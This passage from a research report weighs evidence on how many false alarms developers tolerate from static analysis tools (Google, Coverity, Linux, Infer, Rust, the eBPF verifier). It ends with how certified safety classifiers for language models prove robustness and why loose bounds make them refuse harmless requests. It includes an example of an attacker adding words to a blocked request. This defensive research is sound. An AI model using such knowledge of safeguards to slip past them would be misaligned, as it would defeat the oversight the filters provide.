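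In the review week, this measure was far higher than the ordinary false-alarm share. Of the reviewed warnings, 56% were effective false positives if filing a bug report counts as positive action, and 84% were if only a fix counts. Yet the engineers thought most of the warnings were right. Pugh (2012), in *effective findbugs*, reports about 8,000 individual reviews. In at least 81% of them, the reviewer said that somebody should or must fix the issue, so at most 19% can have dismissed the warning as false, which is within Coverity's target of 20%.

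FindBugs hid other people's reviews from reviewers until they had entered their own, so they were not simply copying one another. The organisers had chosen the bug patterns most relevant to Google, so the warnings were not a random sample of what FindBugs produces. Pugh also reports in his slides that more than 1,500 issues were removed within several days, but he does not explain how this number relates to the roughly 600 fixes, so 16% may understate what was achieved that week.

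### Why a correct warning can go unfixed

FindBugs examined code at Google that was already in use. Ayewah and Pugh (2010), in *The Google FindBugs fixit*, analyzed the data from the review week and found that few of the issues appeared to be causing serious problems. They concluded that engineers had eventually found and fixed most of the interesting problems by other means, though FindBugs could have found them earlier, when they were cheaper to fix. A tool that examines finished code finds only the bugs that remain after testing and daily use, and most of these do little harm.

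Google's later surveys fit this explanation. Developers considered 74% of the issues real problems when the compiler pointed them out in code they had just written, but only 21% of those found in code already checked in. "True or false" is too coarse a distinction for warnings like these. In *Evaluating Static Analysis Defect Warnings On Production Software*, Ayewah, Pugh and colleagues divided FindBugs warnings into false positives, trivial bugs and serious bugs.

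Fixing a bug is also risky. Coverity's customers tended to fix everything if the tool reported fewer than about 1,000 bugs. If it reported more, many of them recorded the existing bugs, left them alone and fixed only new ones. Bessey and colleagues consider this more rational than it seems, because much of the code in a large program has not changed for years, and any change, including a bug fix, might break something that works.

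Developers reject other correct warnings because of their wording. In 2014 Google introduced a check on a Java function that inserts values into text. The function accepts only one kind of placeholder, `%s`, and the check warned programmers who passed more values than the function could insert. About once a week, somebody complained that the warning was wrong because the numbers of placeholders and values matched. The warning was correct every time, because the programmer had used some other placeholder. The team rewrote the message to say that only `%s` works, and the complaints stopped.

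Sadowski and colleagues list six reasons why engineers ignore bug finders' warnings or don't use the tools at all. The tool may be slow or outside their normal routine, the warning may suggest no clear action, they may not trust the results, the bug may never occur in practice, the fix may be too expensive or risky, or they may not understand the warning. Only the lack of trust has much to do with false alarms, so engineers could still ignore or not use a tool that raised none.

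### Which reports Linux developers skipped

The Google figures come mainly from one week organised by the company. *Linux Kernel Developer Responses to Static Analysis Bug Reports* (Guo and Engler, 2009) covers almost two years in which nobody told developers to review reports. Coverity scanned the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, 77 times between February 2006 and December 2007. The scans were part of a public project for open-source software and produced 2,125 reports. Any kernel developer could *triage* a report by examining it and marking it as a true bug, a false positive or unsure. Twenty-six developers triaged 61% of the reports and left the rest.

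The type of checker was the best predictor of whether anyone would look at a report. Developers triaged 86% of the reports about reading a variable before it has a value, but only 38% of those about misusing a negative number that a function returns. Guo and Engler suggest this is because some types of error are more dangerous, and because for some reports developers have to read several functions to tell whether the problem is real. One developer admitted to skipping reports that looked like false positives because he didn't know the code well enough to be sure.

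The age and size of a file also mattered. Developers triaged 71% of the reports in files less than two years old and 54% of those in older files. They triaged 64% of the reports in files under 2,000 lines and 53% of those in longer files.

The three checkers with the highest false-positive rates also had the lowest triage rates. Across all 12 checkers, the rank correlation between the two rates was −0.49, where −1 would mean that more false positives always went with less triage. With only 12 checkers, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about one time in ten. One checker for buffer overruns, which can let an attacker take over a computer, had the fifth-highest false-positive rate, but developers still triaged 79% of its reports.

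Changes over time are better evidence of lost trust. Developers triaged 72% of the initial reports from each of the two checkers with the most false positives, but only 37% and 41% of the reports from later scans. However, the triage rate also fell from 65% to 48% for a checker with the second-lowest false-positive rate, so false alarms can't be the only reason for such a drop.

Guo and Engler also took 280 files that had reports in more than one scan and compared what developers did with each file's successive batches.

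| What happened to the file's reports in the previous scan | Share of reports triaged in the next scan |
|---|---|
| Nobody triaged any | 50% |
| Somebody marked at least one as a false positive | 56% |
| Somebody marked at least one as a true bug | 67% |
| Somebody marked at least one as a true bug and fixed it | 80% |

Developers did less triage after a false positive than after a true bug, as one would expect if false alarms reduce trust, but more than after no activity at all. Guo and Engler's explanation is that triage of any kind shows that somebody cares about the file. This may also account for part of the difference between false positives and true bugs, since developers who fix bugs in a file probably care about it more than those who only dismiss reports.

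Developers confirmed and fixed errors in only 8% of the reports they triaged, or about 100 out of 1,300. Guo and Engler suggest that some developers may have left errors in place on purpose, to mark suspect code until somebody could review it properly.

Directories with more false alarms also tended to have more bugs that users later reported, with a correlation of 0.42, perhaps because code that is too convoluted for the analyzer is also hard for people to get right. A developer who dismisses a false alarm and moves on may therefore overlook a different bug nearby.

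The study has the advantage of recording behaviour instead of opinions. However, its figures come from one tool and one project, which had both volunteer and professional developers and no rules on triage. Only four developers answered the accompanying questionnaire. The study is also not fully independent of Coverity's own account, because Dawson Engler is an author of both.

### What developers said in interviews

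Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers for *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013). Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and most participants worked with a tool while thinking aloud. Sixteen of the 20 were professionals at a large company, and four were graduate students who had worked in industry. All 20 thought static analysis was worth using.

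The most common complaint, made by 19 of the 20 developers, was that many tools did not give enough information to see what the problem was, why it was a problem and what to do instead. Seventeen complained about how hard the tools were to customise, 15 about how badly the tools fitted into their work, and 14 about the output.

The complaints about output included long lists and poor layout as well as false alarms, so not all 14 participants were necessarily put off by false alarms. One participant called a long list of FindBugs warnings without context "a bunch of junk to sift through". Some thought false positives and large numbers of warnings would be less of a burden if the tool presented them better.

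The interviews also show why people switch off more warnings than they need to. Most participants complained that they could not temporarily suppress a single warning. Some tools let them turn off a whole category of warnings instead, but one developer was afraid of forgetting to turn it back on. Others disliked leaving their editor to see the results, or waiting while the tool ran.

Johnson and colleagues interviewed only twenty people, so exact percentages mean little. They note that the consent form or interview script may have hinted at the answers they expected. All twenty had used static analysis tools, so the study doesn't cover people who never tried one.

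### Would fewer false alarms have been enough?

None of the evidence from Coverity, Google, Linux or the interviews comes from an experiment that varied the share of false alarms. Such an experiment could give similar teams the same real warnings, mix in different numbers of false ones, and count how many real bugs each team fixed. Without one, it is hard to separate the effect of false alarms from the effects of other factors that accompany them. For example, a checker that follows a program through many functions is likely to be wrong more often, and its correct reports are also harder to understand.

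There is little doubt that false alarms make developers trust a tool less. Coverity saw this happen, Google's engineers lost confidence in FindBugs, and one of the Linux developers described the same reaction. But 30% does not seem to be a fixed limit on the false alarms people will tolerate. FindBugs failed at Google even though reviewers dismissed fewer than 20% of the selected warnings, and some developers have put up with far more than 30%. In a 2017 post on his blog, Eyes Above The Waves, the programmer Robert O'Callahan described people on various projects working through "reams of false positives" in case a few of the reports were real. He wasn't sure what had changed, but thought developers might have come to value the subtle bugs that these tools find.

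The benefit of checking a report probably matters as much as the number of false alarms. David Cok, a software researcher at Kodak, argued at the 2005 workshop that missed errors also reduce trust in a tool, because users then have to search by hand for errors it was supposed to find. A sound analyzer can spare users this search for the kinds of error it covers, which gives them a reason to deal with every alarm, as the Airbus engineers did.

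## How many false alarms do programmers accept, and does it matter if the check blocks their work?

After three failed attempts to make FindBugs part of everyday work, Google built its own static analysis system and set limits on false alarms. The limit depends on whether programmers can ignore the check. A check that stops code from compiling must produce no effective false positives, while one that reports its findings as code review comments may produce up to 10%.

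Both limits use Google's own measure, the share of reports on which the developer took no positive action. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh et al., 2015) explains why Google preferred it. People who write analyses count a report as false if it is incorrect, while developers count any report they did not want to see. Google adopted the developers' definition because they decide whether a tool has any effect.

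### No false alarms in the compiler

When a compiler check fails, programmers can't run the code until they fix the problem. A warning is less disruptive, but Google repeatedly found that its developers ignored compiler warnings, so its Java and C++ compilers show none. Each check either stops the build or moves to code review.

Sadowski and colleagues describe one of the checks that stop the build. It concerns a Java function that raises an error if its first argument is missing, with the second argument as the error message:

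```
checkNotNull(uid, "uid was null")   // correct
checkNotNull("uid was null", uid)   // arguments swapped
```

The second line tests whether the message is missing, which it never is, so it doesn't catch a missing `uid`. Nobody has a good reason to write this, and a tool can both recognise and correct the mistake.

Before Google turns on a check that can block builds, a team runs it over the company's entire codebase, about two billion lines. The tool generates a fix for every problem it finds, and the team sends each fix to the people responsible for that code. The check starts to block builds only when no problems are left. In a survey of developers who had received these fixes, 57% were happy to get them, 41% were neutral and 2% complained, for example about "busywork". This process also tests the check for false alarms, because a false alarm would show up as a proposed change to code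 that was already correct.

Google's compiler checks therefore reach zero false alarms on Google's own code, but nobody has proved that they would on all programs. The Tricorder paper mentions analyses that could raise false alarms in theory, but only on unusual code that a strictly enforced style guide rules out. Astrée's zero also holds for a narrow class of programs, but Astrée is sound, while Google's checks are simple, unsound bug finders that report only patterns that are almost certainly mistakes. They leave out many serious problems because no tool can always detect them correctly or fix them mechanically. Google meets its limit on false alarms by accepting missed bugs, which a sound checker can't do.

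Taken literally, the limit on effective false positives would barely constrain a blocking check. A programmer whose code won't compile has to respond, so almost no report can count as an effective false positive. Google addresses this by also requiring that the analysis never stop the build for correct code.

### Up to 10% in code review

Google is more lenient about false alarms in Tricorder, the system that shows reports in code review, because authors don't expect every reviewer comment to be right and they judge each suggestion before applying it.

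The 10% cutoff has a weak basis. Sadowski and colleagues say in a footnote that Caitlin Sadowski, the first author, chose it "somewhat arbitrarily". They add that it seems to suit developers well and matches the cutoff for similar systems at other companies. The Tricorder paper names Coverity as an example, but Coverity's published target for its stable checkers was below 20%. The best argument for 10% is that Google has used it for years in a system its developers like.

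Before launching an analyzer, its developers run it on existing code and check a sample of the reports by hand. After the launch, Google relies on buttons next to each report. A reviewer can click "Please fix", the author can click "Apply fix" if the tool suggests one, and either can click "Not useful". From these clicks, Google calculates

not-useful rate = "Not useful" / ("Not useful" + "Please fix" + "Apply fix").

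An analyzer with a rate of 10% or more goes on probation, and its developers have to show progress. The Tricorder team may switch off an analyzer immediately if its rate is above 25%, but usually works with the developers instead. An analyzer for documentation comments started on probation and got below 10%, but in week 24 of 2014 a new bug in it caused a sharp rise in "Not useful" clicks. The developer traced the bug from the click logs and released a fix in week 33.

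Tricorder's overall rate was typically around 5% in late 2014, and its most successful analyzers had rates between 0% and 3%. Google later reported an overall rate of effective false positives just below 5%.

These clicks miss some effective false positives. If a developer reads a correct report and takes no action, the report counts as an effective false positive even though nobody clicked anything. In 2014 Tricorder produced about 93,000 findings on an average day, and people clicked "Please fix" on 716 and "Not useful" on 48, together less than 1% of the findings. Most of the rest never appeared on screen because they concerned lines the programmer had not changed, but Google couldn't measure how many results people saw. The true share of effective false positives could be well above 5%.

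By January 2018, Tricorder was analyzing about 50,000 changes a day and receiving 250 "Not useful" clicks, or one click per 200 changes (0.5%). This figure resembles a false-block rate more than a false-alarm share, because it measures complaints per change rather than per warning. It omits people who were annoyed but didn't click.

### What Microsoft's developers said they would accept

Christakis and Bird (2016), in *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, invited 2,000 randomly selected Microsoft developers to take a survey, and 375 responded. One question was about the largest share of false reports they would tolerate from an analyzer.

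| False-alarm share | Developers who would accept it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 90% |
| 15% | 47% |
| 20% | 24% |

Christakis and Bird advise designers to aim for a false-alarm rate of no more than 15–20%. Their own figures suggest a stricter limit, since more than half of the developers would reject a tool at 15%, and three quarters would at 20%.

The answers are stated preferences, and other parts of the survey make them look less firm. The developers split almost evenly between wanting fewer false alarms and wanting fewer missed errors, with 49.3% preferring fewer false alarms even if the tool missed some real issues. 55% would accept false alarms more readily where they are easy to recognise than where the code is critical, so the effort of dismissing a report mattered slightly more to them than what was at stake.

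Only 9% of respondents, about 34 people, had used program analysis and then stopped. Their three main reasons were that their team no longer required the tool (24%), that they couldn't find one that met their needs (21%), and that they had moved to a team or company that didn't use one (18%). Christakis and Bird conclude that high false-positive rates lead to disuse, but false alarms were not among these three reasons. False alarms did rank third among the difficulties of using an analyzer, behind unsuitable default checks and bad warning messages.

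### The same reports at a different time

Facebook's experience with an analyzer called Infer suggests that the timing of a report can matter more than the share of false alarms. At first the team ran Infer overnight and assigned the results to developers through the company's issue tracker. Developers fixed almost none of them, even though the team had reviewed the results by hand and believed that fewer than 20% were false. Facebook then ran the same analysis on each code change and showed the results in code review, and the fix rate rose to more than 70%, according to the trade publication TechBeacon. Facebook put the fix rate at around 80% when it released Infer to the public.

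Facebook's developers explained that reports from the nightly run interrupted their current work and often reached someone who had not written the flagged code. During code review, by contrast, the author still has the code in mind.

The comparison was not a controlled experiment. The first trial involved only 20 to 30 reports, all on finished code, where the remaining bugs tend to be less important. But the analysis was the same both times, so a difference in false alarms is very unlikely to explain the rise from almost nothing to 70%.

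Infer's record also casts doubt on Google's limit. According to TechBeacon, Facebook aimed to have 70–80% of Infer's reports fixed, which would leave 20–30% unfixed. Google would count nearly all of these as effective false positives, two to three times as many as it allows, but Facebook's developers kept using Infer every day.

### The limits side by side

| Source | Role of the check | Limit | Evidence behind the number |
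|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus, using Astrée | Proof, with every alarm explained | 0 | Needed for the proof, and reached on specific programs |
| Google, compiler | Blocking | 0 effective false positives | Company policy, with a trial on all existing code |
| Google, code review | Advisory | 10% effective false positives | Chosen "somewhat arbitrarily", then kept |
| Microsoft developers | Any analyzer except the compiler | 5% for nine in ten, 15% for about half | Survey with 375 responses |
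| Christakis and Bird | Any analyzer except the compiler | 15–20% | Their reading of the same survey |
| Facebook, Infer | Advisory | 20–30% of reports unfixed | Target fix rate of 70–80% |
| Coverity, stable checkers | Advisory | Below 20% | A vendor's rule of thumb |
| Coverity, where people start to ignore a tool | Advisory | 30% | A vendor's rule of thumb |

All the limits for advisory checks fall between 5% and 30%, but they measure different things, and none of them came from an experiment. Some people accept far more false alarms. O'Callahan (2017), in *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?*, quotes a comment about an extremely expensive tool that flagged non-bugs seemingly at random. The commenter still considered it worthwhile because it caught bugs that people miss.

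The limit on false alarms is zero for checks whose results nobody can ignore. But programmers do tolerate a blocking check that is sometimes wrong, since millions of them use one every working day.

### Type checkers

A type checker is the part of a compiler that makes sure a program applies each operation only to the kind of data it works on. It rejects this correct Java fragment:

```
Object x = "hello";
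int n = x.length();
```

If the fragment could run, `x` would always hold a string and `n` would be 5. But the first line declares `x` as an `Object`, which in Java can be almost anything, including things without a length. The checker relies on the declaration and doesn't work out which values `x` can hold. Like the interval analysis that didn't record that x and y were equal, it discards the fact it would need to accept the code.

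The programmer can solve this by declaring `x` as a `String`, which takes a few seconds. The alternative is an *escape hatch*, a construct that lets a programmer override the check at one point in the program. In Java this is a cast:

```
int n = ((String) x).length();
```

By writing the cast, the programmer asserts that `x` is text. Java checks this when the program runs and raises an error if it is wrong, so the programmer gets a check during the run instead of a guarantee beforehand.

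Few people would call the original rejection a false alarm. Christakis and Bird left the compiler out of their study because using it is a default part of writing software, so their respondents never said how many of its rejections they would accept. Google's rule is that an analysis should never stop the build for correct code, but this evidently doesn't cover the type checker, since the Java compiler stops the build whenever it rejects a correct fragment like this one.

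The Tricorder paper describes a borderline kind of false alarm. Some Google developers annotate their code to record, for instance, which lock protects which variable, and a tool checks the code against the annotations. A report can mean that the program has a bug or that correct code is missing an annotation. Researchers usually don't count the second kind as a false positive, because the developer is supposed to supply the annotation. Some developers do count it, because there was no bug. Whether a rejected correct program counts as a false alarm therefore depends partly on whether programmers think it is their job to supply the missing information.

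Many programmers seem willing to add specifications to their code to help the analyzer. In the Microsoft survey, 79% said they would add at least one type of specification if it improved the analysis, while the other 21% were unwilling or didn't know what such specifications were. 86% of respondents were more willing to add specifications if they were part of the language, as type declarations are.

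None of these studies measures how often a type checker rejects a correct program. That would be hard to measure because a programmer who changes a declaration and compiles again leaves no record.

### Rust's borrow checker

Rust is a programming language for the kind of low-level software that people traditionally write in C. Its compiler contains a *borrow checker*, which prevents errors such as using memory after releasing it. One of its rules is that while one reference can change a piece of data, no other reference to the same data may be in use. The following code is correct, but the borrow checker rejects it:

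```
let mut v = vec![1, 2, 3];
let a = &mut v[0];
let b = &mut v[1];
*a += *b;
```

The code adds the second number in the list `v` to the first. The references `a` and `b` point to different numbers, so they can't interfere. But the borrow checker treats a reference to any element as a reference to the whole list, so it finds two references that can both change `v`.

Here the programmer can copy the second number before changing the first. When the program needs both references, the standard Rust function `split_at_mut` divides a list into two parts that don't overlap and returns a reference to each.

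The borrow checker couldn't verify the inside of that function, so its programmers used Rust's escape hatch, the keyword `unsafe`. Inside a block marked `unsafe`, a programmer may do a few things the compiler can't check, such as following a raw pointer, a plain memory address without Rust's guarantees. *Unsafe in Rust* explains that this lets programmers write essentially any program in the language. Ordinary Rust code inside the block still gets its normal checks, including the borrow checker's, according to the Rust Foundation's *Unsafe Rust in the Wild*. Because the risky code has to be in marked blocks, people know where to look first if something goes wrong.

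Two studies from 2020 measured how common `unsafe` is in *crates*, the packages in which Rust programmers share code. *Is Rust used safely by software developers?* covers about 15,000 crates, and 29% of them use `unsafe` directly. Among the roughly 500 crates that account for 90% of all downloads, more than half do. *How do programmers use unsafe Rust?* covers over 31,000 crates, and 75% of them don't use the keyword. Unsafe blocks occur in 20% of crates, and most are small.

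The first study also covered crates that contain no unsafe code of their own but call some elsewhere. With these included, more than half of the crates contained or called code that the compiler could not fully check. A programmer who calls `split_at_mut` relies on somebody else's reasoning instead of the compiler's checks, though many people have had the chance to examine that reasoning.

These percentages are not rates of false rejection. They include crates that use `unsafe` to call C code, access hardware directly or make a program faster, and one small block is enough to count a crate of 50,000 lines in the 29%. They also leave out programmers who rewrite correct code to satisfy the borrow checker, as in the example. The figures do show that most crates don't use `unsafe`, and that the most popular ones, which many others build on, use it much more often.

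### The eBPF verifier

The third compulsory check, the eBPF verifier, has no such way to bypass it. eBPF lets people run their own small programs inside the Linux kernel, for example to filter network traffic. A mistake there could crash the whole machine, so the kernel accepts a program only if the verifier can establish that the program is safe.

*SafeBPF* (2024) describes the verifier's two passes. The first rejects programs that contain unbounded loops or unreachable instructions, or that exceed the size limit, which is a million instructions for privileged users. The second simulates the program step by step and tracks what each *register*, one of the processor's storage slots, may contain. It rejects the program if a register might hold an ordinary number where the program needs a memory address. The verifier is meant to be sound, although a bug in it can let an unsafe program through.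 *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) also identifies the opposite risk, that an overly conservative verifier will reject many safe programs.

Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, give the example of a program with two one-line functions. The main function reads a number supplied by the kernel, calls the other function to add 1 to it, and returns the last bit of the result. If the programmer compiles the program without optimisation, the verifier rejects it with the message `R2 invalid mem access 'scalar'`, which means that register 2 holds an ordinary number where the program needs an address. The source code is correct, but the compiler has translated it into instructions that make the verifier lose track of an address. The remedy is a different compiler setting, which the message doesn't mention.

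For *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025), Jia, Qin and colleagues searched the change logs of three well-known eBPF projects, Cilium, Aya and Katran. They found 72 changes that developers made because the verifier rejected a program, and confirmed that the original program was safe in every case.

| What the developers did | Changes |
|---|---|
| Split the program up or made it simpler | 27 |
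| Got the compiler to produce instructions the verifier accepts | 22 |
| Changed the code to help the verifier follow it | 15 |
| Worked around a bug in the verifier | 9 |
| Rewrote a standard function | 1 |

(The numbers add up to 74, presumably because some changes belong to two categories.)

One of the worst examples comes from another project, BMC, which speeds up a widely used data cache. The developers designed it as two eBPF programs but had to split them into seven to stay within the verifier's complexity limits. This made the code harder to maintain and slowed data passing between them. Some parts still failed verification, and these false alarms forced the developers to restrict the size of the data BMC could handle.

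Jia and colleagues looked only for workarounds, so their study can't show how often the verifier is wrong. Zheng and colleagues came closer to measuring this by collecting 936 reports from Stack Overflow, GitHub and the kernel's own tests, and reproducing 235 rejections on one version of the kernel. In 191 cases (81%) the program had a bug. In the other 44 (19%) the source code was correct, and the compiler (18), the environment (14) or the verifier itself (12) caused the rejection. If the environment cases, where somebody had set up the system incorrectly, don't count as false alarms, the false-alarm share of the 235 rejections is about 13%.

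That is above Google's limit for an *advisory* check, but it is only a rough estimate. People post questions online when they are stuck, so puzzling rejections are overrepresented, while some of the kernel's test programs are included because the verifier should reject them. None of these studies gives a false-block rate, because nobody counted the safe programs that passed.

Sun (2025) reported a much higher number in a patch proposal to kernel developers, *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*. Of 512 programs that the verifier had rejected, 403 passed once an external solver supplied proofs for the points where it got stuck, so at least 79% of this collection was safe. The kernel maintainer Alexei Starovoitov (2025) replied that many of the failures looked alike. Sun had removed duplicates, which cut the collection from 1,588 files to 512, but a few weaknesses in the verifier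 could still account for most of the failures. The collection is therefore weak evidence of how common false rejections are, although it shows that they are easy to find.

### Is it enough for a check to be predictable, clear and cheap to satisfy?

Programmers stopped using FindBugs even though its warnings were usually right, but they tolerate type checkers that reject correct code. One explanation is that people accept a rejection if they can predict it from a simple rule, the message makes the problem clear, and the code is easy to rewrite. Java's type checker meets all three conditions. The rule behind Rust's borrow checker can also be stated in one sentence, and most of its rejections have a standard fix, though some require a redesign.

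There is good evidence that clear messages matter. At Google, complaints about the placeholder check stopped when the team reworded its message. Zheng and colleagues ran something close to a controlled experiment, with language models instead of people. They gave three models the same 75 rejected eBPF programs to repair, once with the verifier's own output and once with a clearer diagnosis, in the style of Rust's error messages, that showed where the same verifier had lost track. One model's successful repairs rose from 22 to 38, another's from 28 to 38 and the smallest model's from 0 to 8. It is reasonable to guess that people would benefit as much, but the experiment didn't test this.

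The eBPF verifier is the main evidence against the explanation, because it fails on all three counts. Its decision can depend on the compiler setting and the kernel version. In one case from Cilium, kernel developers had already fixed the verifier bug that caused a false rejection, but not in every version in use, so the Cilium team had to change a correct program anyway. The verifier's messages are also poor. In 47% of the rejections that Zheng and colleagues reproduced, the error code was a general one for invalid input, and the most frequent message had nine different causes. Rewriting a program can take as much work as it did for BMC. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) presents five safe programs that the standard verifier still rejects because of code that can never run.

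Despite all this, eBPF has become the standard way to extend the Linux kernel, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. The older alternative is a kernel module, which nobody checks, so a simple mistake can crash the machine. Developers apparently prefer an exasperating verifier to that risk, but they aren't content with it. Jia and colleagues built a replacement that relies on Rust's compiler, and in *VEP*, Wu, Feng and colleagues propose letting programmers add annotations that help a verifier accept their code.

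Google's and Facebook's experience also suggests that clear messages and easy fixes aren't enough to make a check acceptable to developers. Infer's messages and rules were the same in the nightly run as in code review, and only the timing and the recipient changed. Google's developers ignored compiler warnings but had to deal with compiler errors, so compliance with a blocking check doesn't prove that developers find it reasonable. Google requires its compiler checks to be easy to understand and easy to fix, but it also requires zero false alarms, and it could have relaxed the second requirement if the first were enough.

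Whether programmers accept a check may depend more on their alternatives than on any property of the check. A Google developer who disliked FindBugs lost little by ignoring it. Someone who wants to run code in the Linux kernel gets a great deal from eBPF and has no comparable alternative. This also limits what the precedents can show, because the evidence comes from people who kept using the tools. A programmer who found Rust's borrow checker intolerable could go back to C and would not appear in any survey of Rust crates.

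## Where do false alarms come from in a certified AI filter?

A certified AI filter lets a request through only if it can prove that the request has a certain property, much as Astrée accepts a division only if it can prove that the divisor is never 0. But unlike division by zero in C, a harmful request has no formal definition. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason why the safety classifiers that guard language models lack formal guarantees.

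A classifier is a trained model that sorts inputs into classes, in this case harmless and harmful requests. Researchers can sometimes prove that its decision is the same for a request and every input in a stated set around it, a property called *certified robustness*, but they can't prove that the decision is right.

### What a certificate proves

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, define a certificate as a yes-or-no function. For a classifier f, an input x and a set B(x) of inputs around x,

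cert(x) = 1 implies f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in B(x).

B(x) is the *protected set*. For an image, it usually contains all images that differ from x by less than a fixed amount. For a text, it may contain all texts that differ from x by a few inserted, deleted or replaced words.

If cert(x) is 0, the decision may still be the same throughout the set even though the method failed to prove it. Like Astrée, these certificates are sound but not complete.

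Suppose a filter protects against up to two added words, and an attacker adds two words to a request that the classifier blocks. The filter receives only the altered request, so it checks every version with up to two words removed. One of these is the original blocked request, so the proof fails and the filter refuses. The attacker can't get through with any two words, including words nobody has tried. As with programs, testing can't establish this guarantee.

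But a certified decision can still be wrong. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested an established method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The method certified its answers for 70% of the images, but its answer was both certified and correct for only 56%. One in five certified answers was therefore wrong.

A certified filter can block a harmless request for three reasons. The method's bounds may be too loose to prove a true claim. The set that the filter protects around a harmful request may include harmless ones. Or the classifier itself may be wrong.

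### Bounding a network's outputs

Abstract interpretation, the method behind Astrée, is one way to obtain a certificate. It applies to neural networks because they are a simple kind of program. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of earlier neurons by fixed weights, adds the results, and then usually applies a function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged.

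As Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) note in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, such a network has no loops. An analyzer therefore needs no widening, Rice's theorem is no obstacle, and a computer can in principle determine exactly whether the decision changes anywhere in the protected set. However, this can take far too long, because the time that known exact methods need can grow exponentially with the size of the network. The problem is NP-hard, a known result restated in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021).

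Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) therefore used approximations from program analysis in *AI2*. Their analyzer, also named AI2, took these approximations, called abstract domains, from Apron, a software library that Miné helped write. It first encloses the whole set of protected inputs in one geometric shape. Then, for each layer of the network, it computes a new shape that contains every output the layer could produce from the previous shape. If every point in the last shape leads to the same decision, AI2 has proved that the decision is the same for all the protected inputs.

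In one AI2 example, the input is an image of a handwritten 8, and the attacker may brighten any of its 84 lightest pixels by any amount. This allows more than 10^1,154 images. AI2 enclosed them all in a single shape and proved in one run that the network classifies every one as an 8.

How much an analysis can prove depends on the shapes it uses. Gehr and colleagues illustrate this with the four points (a, b) = (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), and a unit that computes 2a − b. A *box* keeps separate bounds for a and b, as interval analysis does. A *zonotope* has slanted sides and is symmetric about its centre, and a *polyhedron* can have any flat sides but no dents.

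| Shape around the four points | Whole-number points inside | Lowest possible value of 2a − b |
|---|---|---|
| The points themselves | 4 | −1 |
| Polyhedron | 5 | −1 |
| Zonotope | 7 | −2 |
| Box | 9 | −3 |

If the proof requires that 2a − b never falls below −2, the box fails and the other two shapes succeed. Zonotopes also proved substantially more than boxes on real networks with up to 53,000 neurons, though the trial was small, with ten images from each of two collections and six degrees of brightening. Polyhedra are the most precise but need too much computation for any sizeable network.

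Singh and colleagues built DeepPoly on a domain designed for neural networks, just as the Astrée team designed domains for flight-control code. For every unit, DeepPoly stores an ordinary interval, plus a lower and an upper bound written in terms of earlier units. To bound a later unit, it replaces each earlier unit with that unit's own bounds and repeats this until only the inputs are left. In an example with two inputs and two outputs, the network's decision is whichever output is larger. Using intervals alone, the first output minus the second could be anywhere from −1 to 5.5, so either output could be larger. Substituting back to the inputs narrows the range to between 1 and 4, which proves that the first output is always larger.

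Singh and colleagues took another technique from program analysis. To certify a network against rotated images, they divided the range of angles into small pieces and analyzed each piece separately. They describe this as a form of trace partitioning and cite a 2007 paper by Rival and Mauborgne. Mauborgne was one of Astrée's developers.

### False alarms from loose bounds

A network with two hidden units is enough to produce a false alarm:

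```
h1 = ReLU(x)
h2 = ReLU(x)
score = h1 - h2
```

Here x is a number that describes a request, and the protected set allows any x from 0 to 1. The filter passes a request only if it can prove that the score is below 0.5. The two units always have the same value, so the score is always 0 and the classifier labels the request harmless.

Interval analysis finds that h1 and h2 both lie in [0, 1], so it puts their difference in [0 − 1, 1 − 0], or [−1, 1]. Because this range includes values of 0.5 and above, the filter refuses a harmless request. The analysis makes the same mistake here as in the program that subtracted y from x, where it did not keep track of the two being equal.

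DeepPoly handles this case correctly. When x can't be negative, ReLU leaves it unchanged, so DeepPoly records that h1 = x and h2 = x. Substituting these into the score gives x − x = 0, and the request passes.

But if the protected set allows x to lie anywhere from −1 to 1, DeepPoly fails too. ReLU's kink at 0 is now inside the range, so DeepPoly has to approximate ReLU with straight lines. It records that each unit is at least 0 and at most 0.5x + 0.5. Its upper bound on the score is then 0.5x + 0.5 − 0, which is 1 when x is 1.

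| Analysis, with x between −1 and 1 | Range computed for the score | Does the request pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 to 1 | No |
| DeepPoly | −1 to 1 | No |
| Tightest straight-line bounds on each unit separately | −0.5 to 0.5 | No |
| DeepPoly, with the range of x split at 0 | 0 | Yes |

The third row adds the constraint that each unit is also at least x. This halves the range, but the highest possible score is then exactly 0.5, and the filter needs a proof that the score is below 0.5. No analysis that bounds each unit separately with straight lines can do better. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, call this limit the single-neuron convex barrier. Bounding both units together would solve the example, but they prove that a barrier remains for some networks no matter how many units an analysis bounds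 together.

They also prove that splitting the input range into suitable pieces can make such an analysis complete. In the example, one cut at 0 is enough because ReLU is a straight line on each side. In a large network, each additional unit whose input range contains a kink can double the number of cases.

Other methods switch to exact computation only when the bounds are inconclusive. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes one that then passes its bounds to an exact optimiser, so it always reaches an answer eventually. The method's developers demonstrated it on a network of 150 neurons. On a harder problem, from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, they first split the inputs into 6,300 regions.

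Safety classifiers for language models are much larger, and most are *transformers*, the type of network language models are built on. Kezins and colleagues explain that approximation errors build up from layer to layer in a transformer until the bounds are too loose to be useful, and that exact methods don't scale to networks this large. A filter that relied on such loose bounds would refuse nearly everything.

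### Randomized smoothing

The other main route uses only the network's outputs. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) take any classifier and run it on many copies of the input, each with different random noise. The most common answer is the decision of a new, *smoothed* classifier. If one answer wins by a wide margin, a small change to the input can't overturn it.

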